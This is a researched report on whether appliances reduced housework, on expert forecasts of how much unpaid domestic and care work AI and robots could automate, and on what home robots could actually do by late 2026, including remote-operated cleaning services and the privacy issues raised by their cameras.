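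Cowan's explanation was partly that housewives lost their helpers. By her account, a housewife in 1950 could produce alone what had taken a staff of three or four in 1850. Once a family owned a washing machine, it had less reason to pay a laundress or send the washing out, so the wife did it herself. Greenwood and colleagues interpret the same decline in paid domestic workers as a sign that machines saved labour. Both can be right, because a household's total hours can fall while the wife's rise. Suppose a wife and a maid each did 30 hours of housework a week, and the wife later did 40 hours with machines and no maid. The total would fall by a third, although the wife would work a third more. Most families never had a maid, though, so this explains more about middle-class homes than about farms and tenements.

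Vanek's comparison also has a weakness, because the group she called housewives changed over time. If the women with the least to do at home were the most likely to take jobs, those who remained housewives would have had larger families or higher standards. Housewives' average hours could then stay the same even if every woman's hours fell.

Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, avoided this problem by estimating hours for the whole population. The economist Valerie Ramey linked old diary studies, each of which covered only certain groups, to modern surveys. Her definition of home production included shopping, household finances and the care of children and older people as well as cooking and cleaning. Her estimates for adults of prime working age are:

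| Change in weekly hours of home production | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1965 | −6 | |
| 1965 to 2005 | −12 | |
| 1900 to 2005 | −18 | +13 |

Average home production across the whole population rose slightly, by about two hours a week per person, according to Daminger's summary. One likely reason is that children, who do little housework, became a smaller share of the population.

Ramey's estimates suggest that appliances alone don't explain why women's housework fell. It fell by only six hours a week in the 65 years when most American homes got electricity, running water and refrigerators. It fell by twice as much in the next 40 years, when many more women took jobs and men did more at home. Dryers, dishwashers and microwaves also spread in the later period, so machines may still have contributed.

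Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, found larger effects using diaries that rural women filled in for the US Department of Agriculture in the 1920s and 1930s. Later generations spent less and less time on cooking and cleaning than these women had, and more time on childcare and shopping made up for only part of the fall. The diaries included names and addresses, so the researchers could find more than 93 per cent of the women in the census and learn about their families.

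They used this information in an Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' averages into two parts. One part comes from differences in the groups' characteristics, such as family size and employment. The other is the difference that would remain between women with the same characteristics. Most of the change was in this second part. Gershuny and Harms attribute it partly to labour-saving technology, which is reasonable, but the method can't separate the effect of washing machines from that of ready-made clothes, tinned soup or husbands' cooking.

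The studies disagree less once it is clear what each total includes. The time American women spent on cooking, cleaning and laundry fell a great deal. Their total unpaid work fell by less, and men's total rose. There is good evidence that machines caused the fall in laundry time, because they saved so much time per load. The evidence is weaker for cooking and cleaning.

### Homes with and without appliances

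All of these historical comparisons use the passage of time as a stand-in for owning machines. *Appliances and their impact* (Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, 2004) tested the effect of ownership more directly, by comparing homes that had a particular machine with homes that did not. It used Australia's 1997 time-use survey, which asked people to keep a diary and list their household's appliances. The study found that domestic technology rarely reduced women's unpaid work and sometimes increased it. It also found that the technology did little to change how women and men divided the work.

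It is hard to measure how much time appliances save because households choose which ones to buy. A family of five might spend ten hours a week on laundry and buy a tumble dryer that cuts this to eight, while a couple next door spends four hours and never buys one. In a survey, the family would spend twice as long on laundry as the couple, although the dryer saved them two hours. Statisticians call this selection. Researchers can adjust for family size and income, but not for things the survey didn't cover, such as how often people change their sheets. The bias can also make machines appear to save more time than they do, if people who dislike housework or work long hours buy more of them.

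Gershuny (2004) made this objection in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work*, a reply in the same journal. He argued that differences between people at one moment are poor evidence of how behaviour changed over time, and that the three researchers had recognised this problem but made the mistake anyway. He added that many other diary surveys since 1980 had also recorded household equipment, but that researchers seldom used the information because it is hard to interpret.

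The Australian survey was also limited because nearly every home already had a refrigerator and a washing machine by 1997, so comparing owners with non-owners could reveal little about the machines that had replaced the hardest work. Even a useful appliance might have had an effect too small to detect. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Social Trends, 1999* (1999) reports from the same survey that women spent about 40 minutes a day on laundry and clothes care, out of more than three and a half hours of domestic work. A machine that halved laundry time would have reduced their total by about 9 per cent.

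A better design follows the same homes before and after they make a change. *Domestic Outsourcing, Housework Time, and Subjective Time Pressure* did this for paid help, using repeated surveys of 5,124 Australian couples. Earlier research had left it unclear whether hiring help saved any time. After accounting for differences between couples who hire help and those who don't, the study found that hiring help reduced housework, narrowed the gap between women and men, and left women feeling less rushed. This shows that a saving can be real even when a one-off survey finds almost none, though it doesn't prove that a dishwasher would have the same effects.

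Robot vacuum cleaners would be a good subject for such a study. Hertog and colleagues cite sales of 18.6 million household service robots worldwide in 2019, with robot vacuums and floor mops the most popular kinds. Sales figures don't measure how much time these machines save, and comparing owners with non-owners would again mislead if people with large floors or shedding dogs are more likely to buy one. The possible saving is modest, since Americans spent an average of 20 minutes a day on all interior cleaning in 2025, including dusting and scrubbing the bath. Someone also still has to pick up toys from the floor before a robot vacuum can clean it.

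### Where the time went

Some of the saved time went into higher standards. For example, Daminger notes that people stopped wearing the same shirt for days, and that vacuum cleaners picked up dirt a broom would have left. To count as a good housekeeper in the 1950s, a woman had to keep a cleaner home than her mother had. Machines made higher standards easier to meet, but advertising and growing awareness of hygiene also encouraged them, and Daminger knows of no proof that the machines caused the change. The extra work had some benefit, since clean clothes and floors are worth having. But when everyone's standards rise, part of that work only keeps a family from looking dirty compared with its neighbours.

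Shopping grew as production moved out of the home. Factories took over making clothes and preparing much of the food, and households then had to fetch what they had once made, a job that fell mostly to women. Large stores that many families could reach only by car replaced shops a few streets away.

American mothers and fathers also spent more time with their children between 1965 and 2012, according to time diaries discussed on the sociology website The Society Pages. Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey's *The Rug Rat Race* (2010) dates the sharp rise to the mid-1990s and finds that it was largest among parents with a college education. Becker's theory does not easily explain this, because these parents' wages were rising and an hour at home meant giving up more pay than before. The Rameys attribute the rise to competition for places at selective colleges, which led parents to spend more time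 on coaching and organised activities. As evidence, they point to Canada, where admission is less competitive and parents' time did not rise in the same way.

Hertog and colleagues report that the main appliances were in nearly every home in Britain and Japan by the late 1970s, and that time spent on domestic work has fallen little since 1980. If the American rise in childcare began in the mid-1990s, few parents can have been using hours that a washing machine had just freed. Appliances probably gave parents time to meet a new demand that appeared later for other reasons.

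### What carries over to AI

Cheaper robots and better software could raise standards again. A household with a robot that cleans every night might come to expect freshly cleaned floors every morning, and a chatbot that makes birthday parties easier to plan could lead to more elaborate parties. Families might also stop paying cleaners and do the work themselves with a robot's help, as they once stopped paying laundresses and did the washing themselves. If prices fall gradually, well-off households will probably buy first, as they did with earlier appliances.

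A washing machine did only part of the laundry, but a robot might do all of it without help. Extra washing would then use electricity and add wear to the machine, but take little human time. If someone had to supervise the robot or finish its work, washing more to meet higher standards could still use up some of the time saved.

AI software can also help with tasks that earlier machines barely affected, such as ordering groceries, comparing prices and managing bills. Time spent on this kind of housework grew or held steady while time spent scrubbing fell. It is harder to say whether AI would reduce the time parents spend on their children, because those who spend it to give a child an advantage may use any time saved to do more.

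Households also have fewer hours of housework left to save than they did in 1900. American women spent about 11 hours a week on cooking, cleaning and laundry in 2025, and men about 5.5. A couple with those averages would spend about 17 hours, compared with the 58 that Greenwood and colleagues assumed for 1900. In the simplified version of their model, cutting housework from 58 hours to 18 reduced the loss from taking a job by 0.050. Cutting the remaining 17 hours to zero would reduce it by about 0.013, a little over a quarter as much. Most women also already have paid jobs. Even a robot that did all of these chores would therefore probably raise women's employment much less than running water, electricity and the washing machine did, if the model is right about their effects.

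## How much housework and care do experts think can be automated?

Two studies published in 2023 estimated how much housework and care technology might take over within ten or twenty years. Hertog and colleagues used forecasts about paid jobs to estimate that it could take over 50 to 60 per cent of the time people spend on unpaid work. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, surveyed 65 AI experts, whose average estimate was 39 per cent. The two teams shared some members, and both relied on judgments made before ChatGPT appeared and before companies began offering humanoid robots to households.

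### Borrowing scores from paid jobs

An automation score is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely machines are to take over a task or what share of its time they could save. The best-known scores come from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers who predicted in 2013 that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation in "perhaps a decade or two". According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, machine learning researchers looked through 702 occupations for this study and labelled 37 fully automatable and 33 not automatable. An algorithm trained on those 70 labels then estimated the probability of automation for each of the other 632.

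Hertog and colleagues used these American scores and two sets that build on them. Nomura Research Institute, in Japan, repeated the method with descriptions of 601 Japanese occupations. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published scores for England. It split Frey and Osborne's probabilities among the tasks workers report doing, then used the results to calculate a score for each occupation that estimates the share of the job machines could do.

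The calculation had three steps:

1. The team sorted the unpaid work in British and Japanese time diaries into 19 tasks.
2. It matched each task to similar paid occupations, mostly following a method that Japan's government uses to put a money value on unpaid work. Cooking, for example, got the average score of cooks, bakers and pastry chefs.
3. It cut the time each person spent on a task by that task's score:

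T′ = T(1 − a)

Here T is the time the task takes now, a is the score and T′ is the time it would take after automation. With a score of 0.80, an hour of cooking would take 12 minutes.

| Task | Matched paid work | Frey and Osborne | Nomura | ONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooks, bakers, pastry chefs | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Cleaning | Cleaners | 0.66 | 0.995 | 0.68 |
| Laundry and ironing | Launderers, pressers | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
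| Gardening | Gardeners, groundskeepers | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Shopping | Cleaners, maids | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Household management | Cleaners, maids | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Physical childcare | Childcare workers | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.56 |
| Care of an adult | Care workers, home helpers | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The diaries came from 7,147 people aged 20 to 59 and described weekdays in 2014–15 in the UK and 2016 in Japan. All three sets of scores gave a total saving of 50 to 60 per cent. Among people who did any unpaid work, women would save about 3.5 hours a day in Japan and 3 hours in the UK, while men would save just under an hour in Japan and 1.5 hours in the UK. Women would save more time because they do more of the work, but their share of the remaining work would stay about the same if both sexes' hours fell by a similar percentage.

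### From saved hours to paid jobs

Hertog and colleagues then asked how many people might be able to take paid work with the time saved. They looked at people who were neither employed nor studying and who did unpaid work between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on weekdays. They counted anyone who would have more than eight of those twelve hours free after automation as a potential full-time worker, and anyone who would have four to eight hours free as a potential part-time worker.

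| Share of the age group who could take a job | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Women, Japan | about 2% | 5–7% |
| Women, UK | about 0.5% | about 4% |
| Men, UK | about 1% | about 2% |
| Men, Japan | about 0.3% | about 1% |

At most, automation would free 9.3 per cent of women in Japan and 5.8 per cent in the UK to take a job of either kind. British women do most of their unpaid work between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., so even a large cut in that work would rarely leave them eight free hours. Women of an age to have young children would save the most time but be the least likely to save enough to take a job, because childcare fills the day and is hard to automate according to most of the scores.

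The team calls these figures upper bounds for several reasons. People stay out of work for reasons other than housework. The calculation assumes that every household adopts the technology, regardless of its cost or whether the family wants it. It also takes saved time out of the afternoon first, then the morning and then the early evening, which gives each person the best chance of a long free stretch. In practice, some chores, such as giving a child dinner, have to be done at particular times.

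### Problems with the borrowed scores

Frey and Osborne's scores, and Nomura's, are probabilities of full automation. A score of 0.80 for cooking literally means a four-in-five chance that machines do all the cooking and a one-in-five chance that nothing changes. Hertog and colleagues read it as an 80 per cent cut in cooking time. They argue that the two readings give similar results across many tasks if no single task dominates.

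That argument works for the average if machines take over each task completely or not at all. But there are only 19 tasks, and eight of them depend on just two forecasts, one for cleaners and maids and one for childcare workers. If either forecast is wrong, a large part of the total is wrong too. The all-or-nothing assumption also ignores machines that do part of a task, as nearly all household appliances have so far. A robot that only chops vegetables still saves a cook time, so the scores may be too low in this respect.

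Hertog and colleagues accept, however, that scores from paid occupations may be too high for homes because of differences in scale. A hotel laundry, unlike a family, can spread the cost of a folding machine over thousands of sheets. The scores also measure how much further automation could go beyond what is already usual in an occupation, so they may not transfer directly to homes, where the existing equipment differs from that of, say, a restaurant kitchen.

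The matching is weakest for shopping and household management, which the team linked to cleaners and maids. This makes some sense for putting a money value on unpaid work, because a family might well pay a housekeeper to run errands, but much less for forecasting automation. A cleaner's score depends on whether a machine can do tasks like mopping a floor, while comparing prices or keeping track of bills mostly takes information and judgment. A bookkeeper or personal assistant would be a closer match. The mismatch affects tasks that AI software could help with before any robot arrives.

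### Why the three totals agree

The three sets of scores differ most on childcare. Someone who spends 75 minutes a day on it would save 6 minutes by Frey and Osborne's score, 14 seconds by Nomura's and 42 minutes by the ONS score. The ONS scores imply that looking after a baby is easier to automate than gardening.

The next table shows how the totals can still agree. It uses a day with 290 minutes of unpaid work, the weekday average for British women in the study. About a quarter of that time goes to childcare, and the split among the other tasks is illustrative.

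| Task | Minutes now | Saved, Frey and Osborne | Saved, Nomura | Saved, ONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 70 | 56 | 32 | 43 |
| Cleaning | 60 | 40 | 60 | 41 |
| Laundry | 30 | 23 | 27 | 20 |
| Shopping | 55 | 36 | 45 | 37 |
| Childcare | 75 | 6 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 290 | 161 (56%) | 164 (57%) | 183 (63%) |

Automation would save 24 fewer minutes of cooking by Nomura's scores than by Frey and Osborne's, but 20 more minutes of cleaning, and most of the other differences cancel out too. They don't cancel out for people whose days are far from the average. A parent at home with a baby might spend four hours on childcare and one hour cooking. That parent would save 68 minutes by Frey and Osborne's scores, 28 by Nomura's and 171 by the ONS's.

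So the agreement between the three sets of forecasts adds little confidence in the 50–60 per cent figure. All three also go back to the same work by Frey and Osborne, which means they aren't independent. And the ONS scores for household tasks all lie between 0.49 and 0.69, so any mix of tasks would produce a saving in that range.

### Asking AI experts directly

Lehdonvirta and colleagues avoided the matching problem by asking experts directly about household tasks. They also criticized earlier studies for treating a few machine learning researchers' opinions as fact. Between September 2020 and June 2021, they surveyed 29 experts in the UK and 36 in Japan from universities, corporate research and business, and deliberately recruited women.

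The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then change their own. Each expert used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate what percentage of the time now spent on a task could be automated with AI technology in five years and in ten. The researchers asked the experts with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them, then shared the explanations anonymously with the group. In the next round, 57 of the 65 experts revised at least one estimate, and the answers moved somewhat closer together.

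These are some of the average answers in *The future(s) of unpaid work*:

| Task | Time saved within 5 years | Time saved within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
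| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 27% | 39% |

The experts gave grocery shopping the highest estimate for automation and physical childcare the lowest. Their ten-year estimates averaged 44 per cent for housework and 28 per cent for care. The overall average gives mending clothes the same weight as cooking, although people spend far more time cooking. Applying the ten-year estimates to the 290-minute day above, with the two kinds of shopping averaged, gives a saving of 119 minutes, or 41 per cent. Weighting by time therefore makes little difference, and the experts' forecast is still well below the 56 to 63 per cent from the borrowed scores.

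The experts were supposed to consider only what was technically possible, but many didn't. When they explained why care would be hard to automate, they wrote mostly about whether society would accept machines looking after children, how it might affect a child's development, and privacy. The 21 per cent estimate for physical childcare is therefore partly a forecast about attitudes. One expert thought machines could do most manual tasks in a home designed for them, and that the real obstacle was cost.

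### Differences between the experts

Individual experts' estimates of the saving across all tasks in ten years ranged from 9 to 72 per cent. British experts averaged 42 per cent and Japanese experts 36 per cent. Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that the British ten-year estimates were 33 per cent higher, but 42 is only about 17 per cent more than 36. The 33 per cent figure matches the five-year estimates, which averaged 32 per cent among British experts and 24 per cent among Japanese experts.

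In the UK, men expected more automation than women did, at 46 per cent against 38. In Japan, men expected less than women, at 35 per cent against 38. The researchers suggest that many Japanese men in expert jobs have hardly done any housework and so see little demand for expensive machines, while Japanese women in the same jobs have had to fit a career around it. In the University of Oxford's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated*, Nobuko Nagase, one of the researchers, worries that low expectations among Japan's mostly male AI experts could delay the technology there.

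This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The sample was small and not random, the gap between Japanese men and women was only two or three points, and the groups may also have differed in age. The differences by profession may be more useful. Experts in corporate research and development, who include the people trying to build such products, expected 35 per cent, compared with 40 among academics and 42 in business. Business experts also answered exactly 50 per cent unusually often, which suggests that some of them were guessing.

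### Would households use it?

Both studies estimate what technology could do if everyone used it. For a follow-up, *Intergenerational Transfer of Care Work* (2023), Fukuda, Hertog and colleagues multiplied the experts' percentages by the share of people who said they would use automation for each task. The shares came from surveys of about 15,000 people in Japan and 11,600 in the UK. In a projection to 2060, the predicted saving fell to 14.2 per cent of unpaid work in Japan and 12.7 per cent in the UK. For childcare it was under 5 per cent in both countries.

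Those figures may be too low. If the experts had already lowered their childcare estimates because parents would object, multiplying them by parents' willingness counts the objection twice. People are also poor judges of whether they would use a machine they have never seen.

Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026), in *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, asked 4,951 married people to imagine preparing meals and to choose between a cooking robot, paid help, their spouse's help and doing all the work themselves. The prices and the time saved varied between scenarios. A model fitted to the answers predicts that 22 to 29 per cent would use the robot at its expected price, and that a subsidy covering two-thirds of the price would add only about 2 per cent.

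The subsidy had a small effect partly because the imagined robot was already cheap. Even at the higher of the two prices in the simulation, saving an hour of cooking would cost about 1,140 yen, less than the 1,400 yen women could earn in that hour under the model's assumptions. People who refuse the robot at that price have some other reason. Omori and colleagues point to safety, reliability and privacy, but this is an interpretation, because the scenarios didn't vary any of these. The result also doesn't show that a subsidy would fail for a robot that costs as much as a car.

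### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The experts answered in 2020 and 2021, and the research project's own page, Nihon University's *Data and Methods*, dates their forecasts to 2026 and 2031. The five-year forecast, an average of 27 per cent, is therefore due now. News reports have given later dates for the ten-year forecast of 39 per cent. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) counted ten years from publication and gave 2033, and the World Economic Forum's *Robots Could Be Doing 40% of Your Chores by 2035* gave 2035. The World Economic Forum article also presented what machines could do as what they will do.

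The experts thought AI could save about a third of cleaning and cooking time by 2026. Time diaries can't show whether that forecast was right, because it was about what technology could save, and most households may not have bought the technology. But it looks too high for physical chores, since the first humanoid cleaners have only just reached homes. Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* describes a San Francisco start-up that recently began hiring them out, at a time when such cleaners cost about $30 an hour. An earlier panel was also a little too optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, by Stone, Brooks and colleagues, predicted in 2016 that research on robot arms would become useful in the home "perhaps around 2025".

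The forecasts may be too low for tasks that consist mostly of finding information, explaining and choosing. AI researchers as a group have come to expect faster progress since the household survey closed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. If the household experts' views have shifted in the same way, they would probably now give higher figures for shopping, using services and teaching a child.

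Newer forecasts rarely cover chores directly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expects AI to assist in 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030 and to provide daily companionship for 15 per cent of adults. The panel has 339 members, far more than the household survey, but its figure for work counts the hours in which AI helps rather than the hours it saves.

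Forecasts for robots vary widely. Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, with the cost of parts for a Chinese-made one falling from $35,000 to under $17,000 over five years (Fortune, 2026). Investment banks have reasons to be enthusiastic about new industries, so this forecast may be optimistic. Even if all 1.2 million humanoids went to homes, they would equal only about a fifteenth of the household robots that companies sold in 2019.

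Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner and sat on the 2016 panel, is much more sceptical. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. His record lends this some weight, since he has reviewed his 2018 predictions every year and finds that, if anything, they were slightly too optimistic. One of them, according to the Arizona Daily Star, was that no robot would be able to help an older person with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028.

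If Brooks is right about robot hands, the experts' ten-year forecasts for cooking, laundry and physical care will probably prove too high in 2031. Their forecast for grocery shopping could still be accurate, because ordering food online doesn't require a robot hand, although someone still has to put the food away.

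## What housework can robots do in 2026?

Robots already vacuum floors and mow lawns in ordinary homes. Rivière and Denain (2026) put the market for these machines at about $10 billion in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. Each machine does one job, mostly by driving around, whereas cooking, laundry and tidying need hands. In tests, robots working without human control have folded clothes, made beds and loaded dishwashers, but they are slow and often fail. People in San Francisco can now hire humanoid robots to clean their homes, but these robots depend on remote human operators.

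### Why homes are difficult

A factory can arrange its parts, lighting and floor space around a robot, but few families would rearrange a home for one. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement by the robotics AI company Physical Intelligence, describes two kinds of difficulty for a robot in a home. The robot has to pick up a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even if it has never seen them before and they are in a pile of dirty dishes. It also has to identify the laundry basket, not the bed, as the place for clothes.

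Homes also keep changing, and Rivière and Denain point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying a new duvet. A robot may be able to load an empty dishwasher but not a nearly full one, or rinse a just-used plate but not one with dried-on egg.

Soft items are harder for robots to handle than rigid ones because they fall into a new shape each time someone drops them. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95 per cent of T-shirts and shorts but only 75 per cent of harder items such as jeans. An inside-out T-shirt took them about twenty times as long as it would a person. By contrast, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without any help, with a 99.4 per cent success rate at about 60 per cent of human speed. Folding is much easier to automate when every item is the same, as in a commercial laundry.

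### From camera images to movements

Many of the newest home robots use a vision-language-action model, an AI system that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers start with a model trained on pictures and text from the web to describe images, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that somebody teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it.

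Physical Intelligence's π0.5 works in a loop:

1. The model receives the latest camera images and a general instruction, such as "clean the bedroom".
2. It writes down the next step in words, for example "pick up the pillow".
3. A smaller component, called the action expert, converts that step and the images into 50 successive commands for the robot's joints, enough for one second of movement.
4. The robot moves, the cameras supply new images, and the loop starts again. If someone has taken the pillow away in the meantime, the model can change its plan.

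The company tested how much each kind of training data mattered by leaving it out. With all the data, the robot succeeded 94 per cent of the time at putting named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time without the pictures and text from the web, which gave it general knowledge of what objects look like, and 31 per cent of the time without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes.

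### Tests in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested wheeled robots with arms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots had to put away dishes, make beds and clear bedroom floors. They completed 83 per cent of the subtasks, such as putting an object in the right place. If a robot had an 83 per cent chance of completing each step, independently of the others, it would finish a ten-step job only about 16 per cent of the time.

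The test did suggest that a robot doesn't need to train in the customer's home. After training in about 100 different homes, π0.5 did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports early success with chores the model had not practised. Told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several rounds of coaching, the company trained the model to generate those steps itself, and the robot could then do the task without help. In another test, π0.7 folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never been used for folding in training. It succeeded as often as expert human operators, who had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience but were trying those arms for the first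 time.

Physical Intelligence's newest release, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), lets other firms adapt the company's models to their own robots. The examples include a wheel loader at a site in Utah and a robot that smooths machine parts, so the release adds little evidence about what robots can do in homes.

The largest recent home test came from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes how Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its Helix 2.5 model on three chores:

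- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all of 13 to 15 toys.
- To make a bed, it had to pull the pillows and duvet up into place and leave the duvet flat.
- To fold towels, it had to fold them completely and put them in a basket.

Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure counted a trial as a failure if the job was only partly finished or a person had to step in for safety. A model given the same training on the three chores, but not the earlier training on Figure's large collection of human behaviour, succeeded 9 per cent of the time.

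Figure's 56 per cent may be a better result than Physical Intelligence's 83 per cent, because Figure counted whole jobs. A robot that clears all 14 toys in 56 per cent of its attempts must succeed with about 96 per cent of individual toys, again assuming that success with one toy doesn't affect success with the others. But the companies tested different chores in different homes, and each ran its own test.

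Figure's result also has limits. The company had trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so the test measured whether it could repeat familiar jobs in new surroundings. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. The robot was also slow with soft items. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) notes that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one demonstration. It tidied a living room in only about a minute and a half, with a person handing it the basket.

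### Which chores are closest

Rivière and Denain rated six household chores in February 2026, using the best evidence they could find for any type of robot. A rating of "validated in lab" means that robots had shown most of the necessary skills with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions.

| Chore | Rating | What robots still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
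| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Reliable success at the first attempt |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that could do dishes, storage and surfaces |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Lifting the bag out of the bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Pouring without spills, and coping with new plants |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | A whole recipe, such as pasta or a salad |

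Folding laundry ranks above cooking and cleaning up afterwards in the table, but automating it would save less time. Americans spend about four times as long on cooking and cleanup as on laundry, and folding is only part of the laundry. Figure's later test covered towels, beds and toys, so it strengthened the evidence for chores that were already near the top of the table.

Robots were two to ten times slower than people at most of these chores. Rivière and Denain argue that this matters less at home than it seems, because the owner can do something else while the robot spends half an hour on the laundry. Their argument depends on the owner being able to leave the robot unattended. Someone who has to stay nearby in case it drops a glass can't go out.

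### Chatbots at the controls

Companies have also begun to connect general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, to robots. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model wrote and ran code to move the robot. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms.

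OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. But 30 of Astra's successes came from perfect scores at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. The models did badly at housework. In 90 attempts between them, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

Specially trained robots have done better with dishes. Rivière and Denain describe a Figure humanoid that loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started the wash, roughly 40 per cent slower than a person. So the poor scores reflect this way of controlling a robot more than a limit on what any robot can do. Similarly, Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller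 that could already move the robot.

These results may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot-control systems by their odds of outscoring an older Physical Intelligence model. The leading system's odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model still finishes only one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing.

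Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of those tasks, for $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. The forecasts differ so much that neither is a good basis for planning, and the faster one projects twelve months ahead from less than three months of data.

### Robots in customers' homes

Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, has one of the clearest records of humanoid robots doing paid housework. By September 2026, after about a month in business, it had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums. Min's *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* reports that the service costs $30 per robot for an hour, currently the longest session available. The robots vacuum, clear clutter, wipe surfaces and take out rubbish. Tau admits that they are slower and less capable than a human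 cleaner. A trained operator controls each robot remotely, watching through its cameras, so the cleaning is not yet automated.

Other companies are trying different arrangements. Gatsby charges $150 a visit, and reports conflict on how much its robots do without an operator. A service in Shenzhen sends a robot and a human cleaner together. This makes sense while robots fail so often, because the cleaner can finish what the robot can't, but the customer still pays for the cleaner's time. Giga World plans a trial in 100 households in Wuhan.

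The best-known robot for sale to households is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. 1X promised to start American deliveries in 2026, with subscriptions later and other countries from 2027. At the beginning of October, Salvador still described these as company plans, not evidence of widespread use. Customers reserve a NEO with a refundable $200 deposit, so the number of deposits is a poor guide to the number of robots at work.

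Accounts differ on how independently NEO works. According to Salvador, 1X promises basic autonomy on delivery, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected operators to control the robot at first. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as already on sale but working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

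Both descriptions could be accurate for different chores. NEO might fetch a cup by itself but need an operator to load the dishwasher. The operator's share of the work would then depend on which chores the family asked for. 1X has also given the robot new hands with touch sensors and finer control of force. Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that a robot with good hands still needs reliable autonomy before it can take over everyday chores.

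### Cameras in the bedroom

Tau's robots record continuously from cameras on the head and wrists, and collect depth data that maps the rooms and objects. A human cleaner would also see an unmade bed or medicine bottles, but wouldn't usually film them. Min reports that the company uses the recordings to train its AI models and keeps them indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. Tau disables the microphones, and says it doesn't sell customers' personal information or use the footage for behavioural advertising.

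Footage recorded in homes may include children and guests who have not agreed to be recorded. A thief who obtained the recordings could learn a home's layout and contents. Deleting a recording may not remove what a model has already learned from it.

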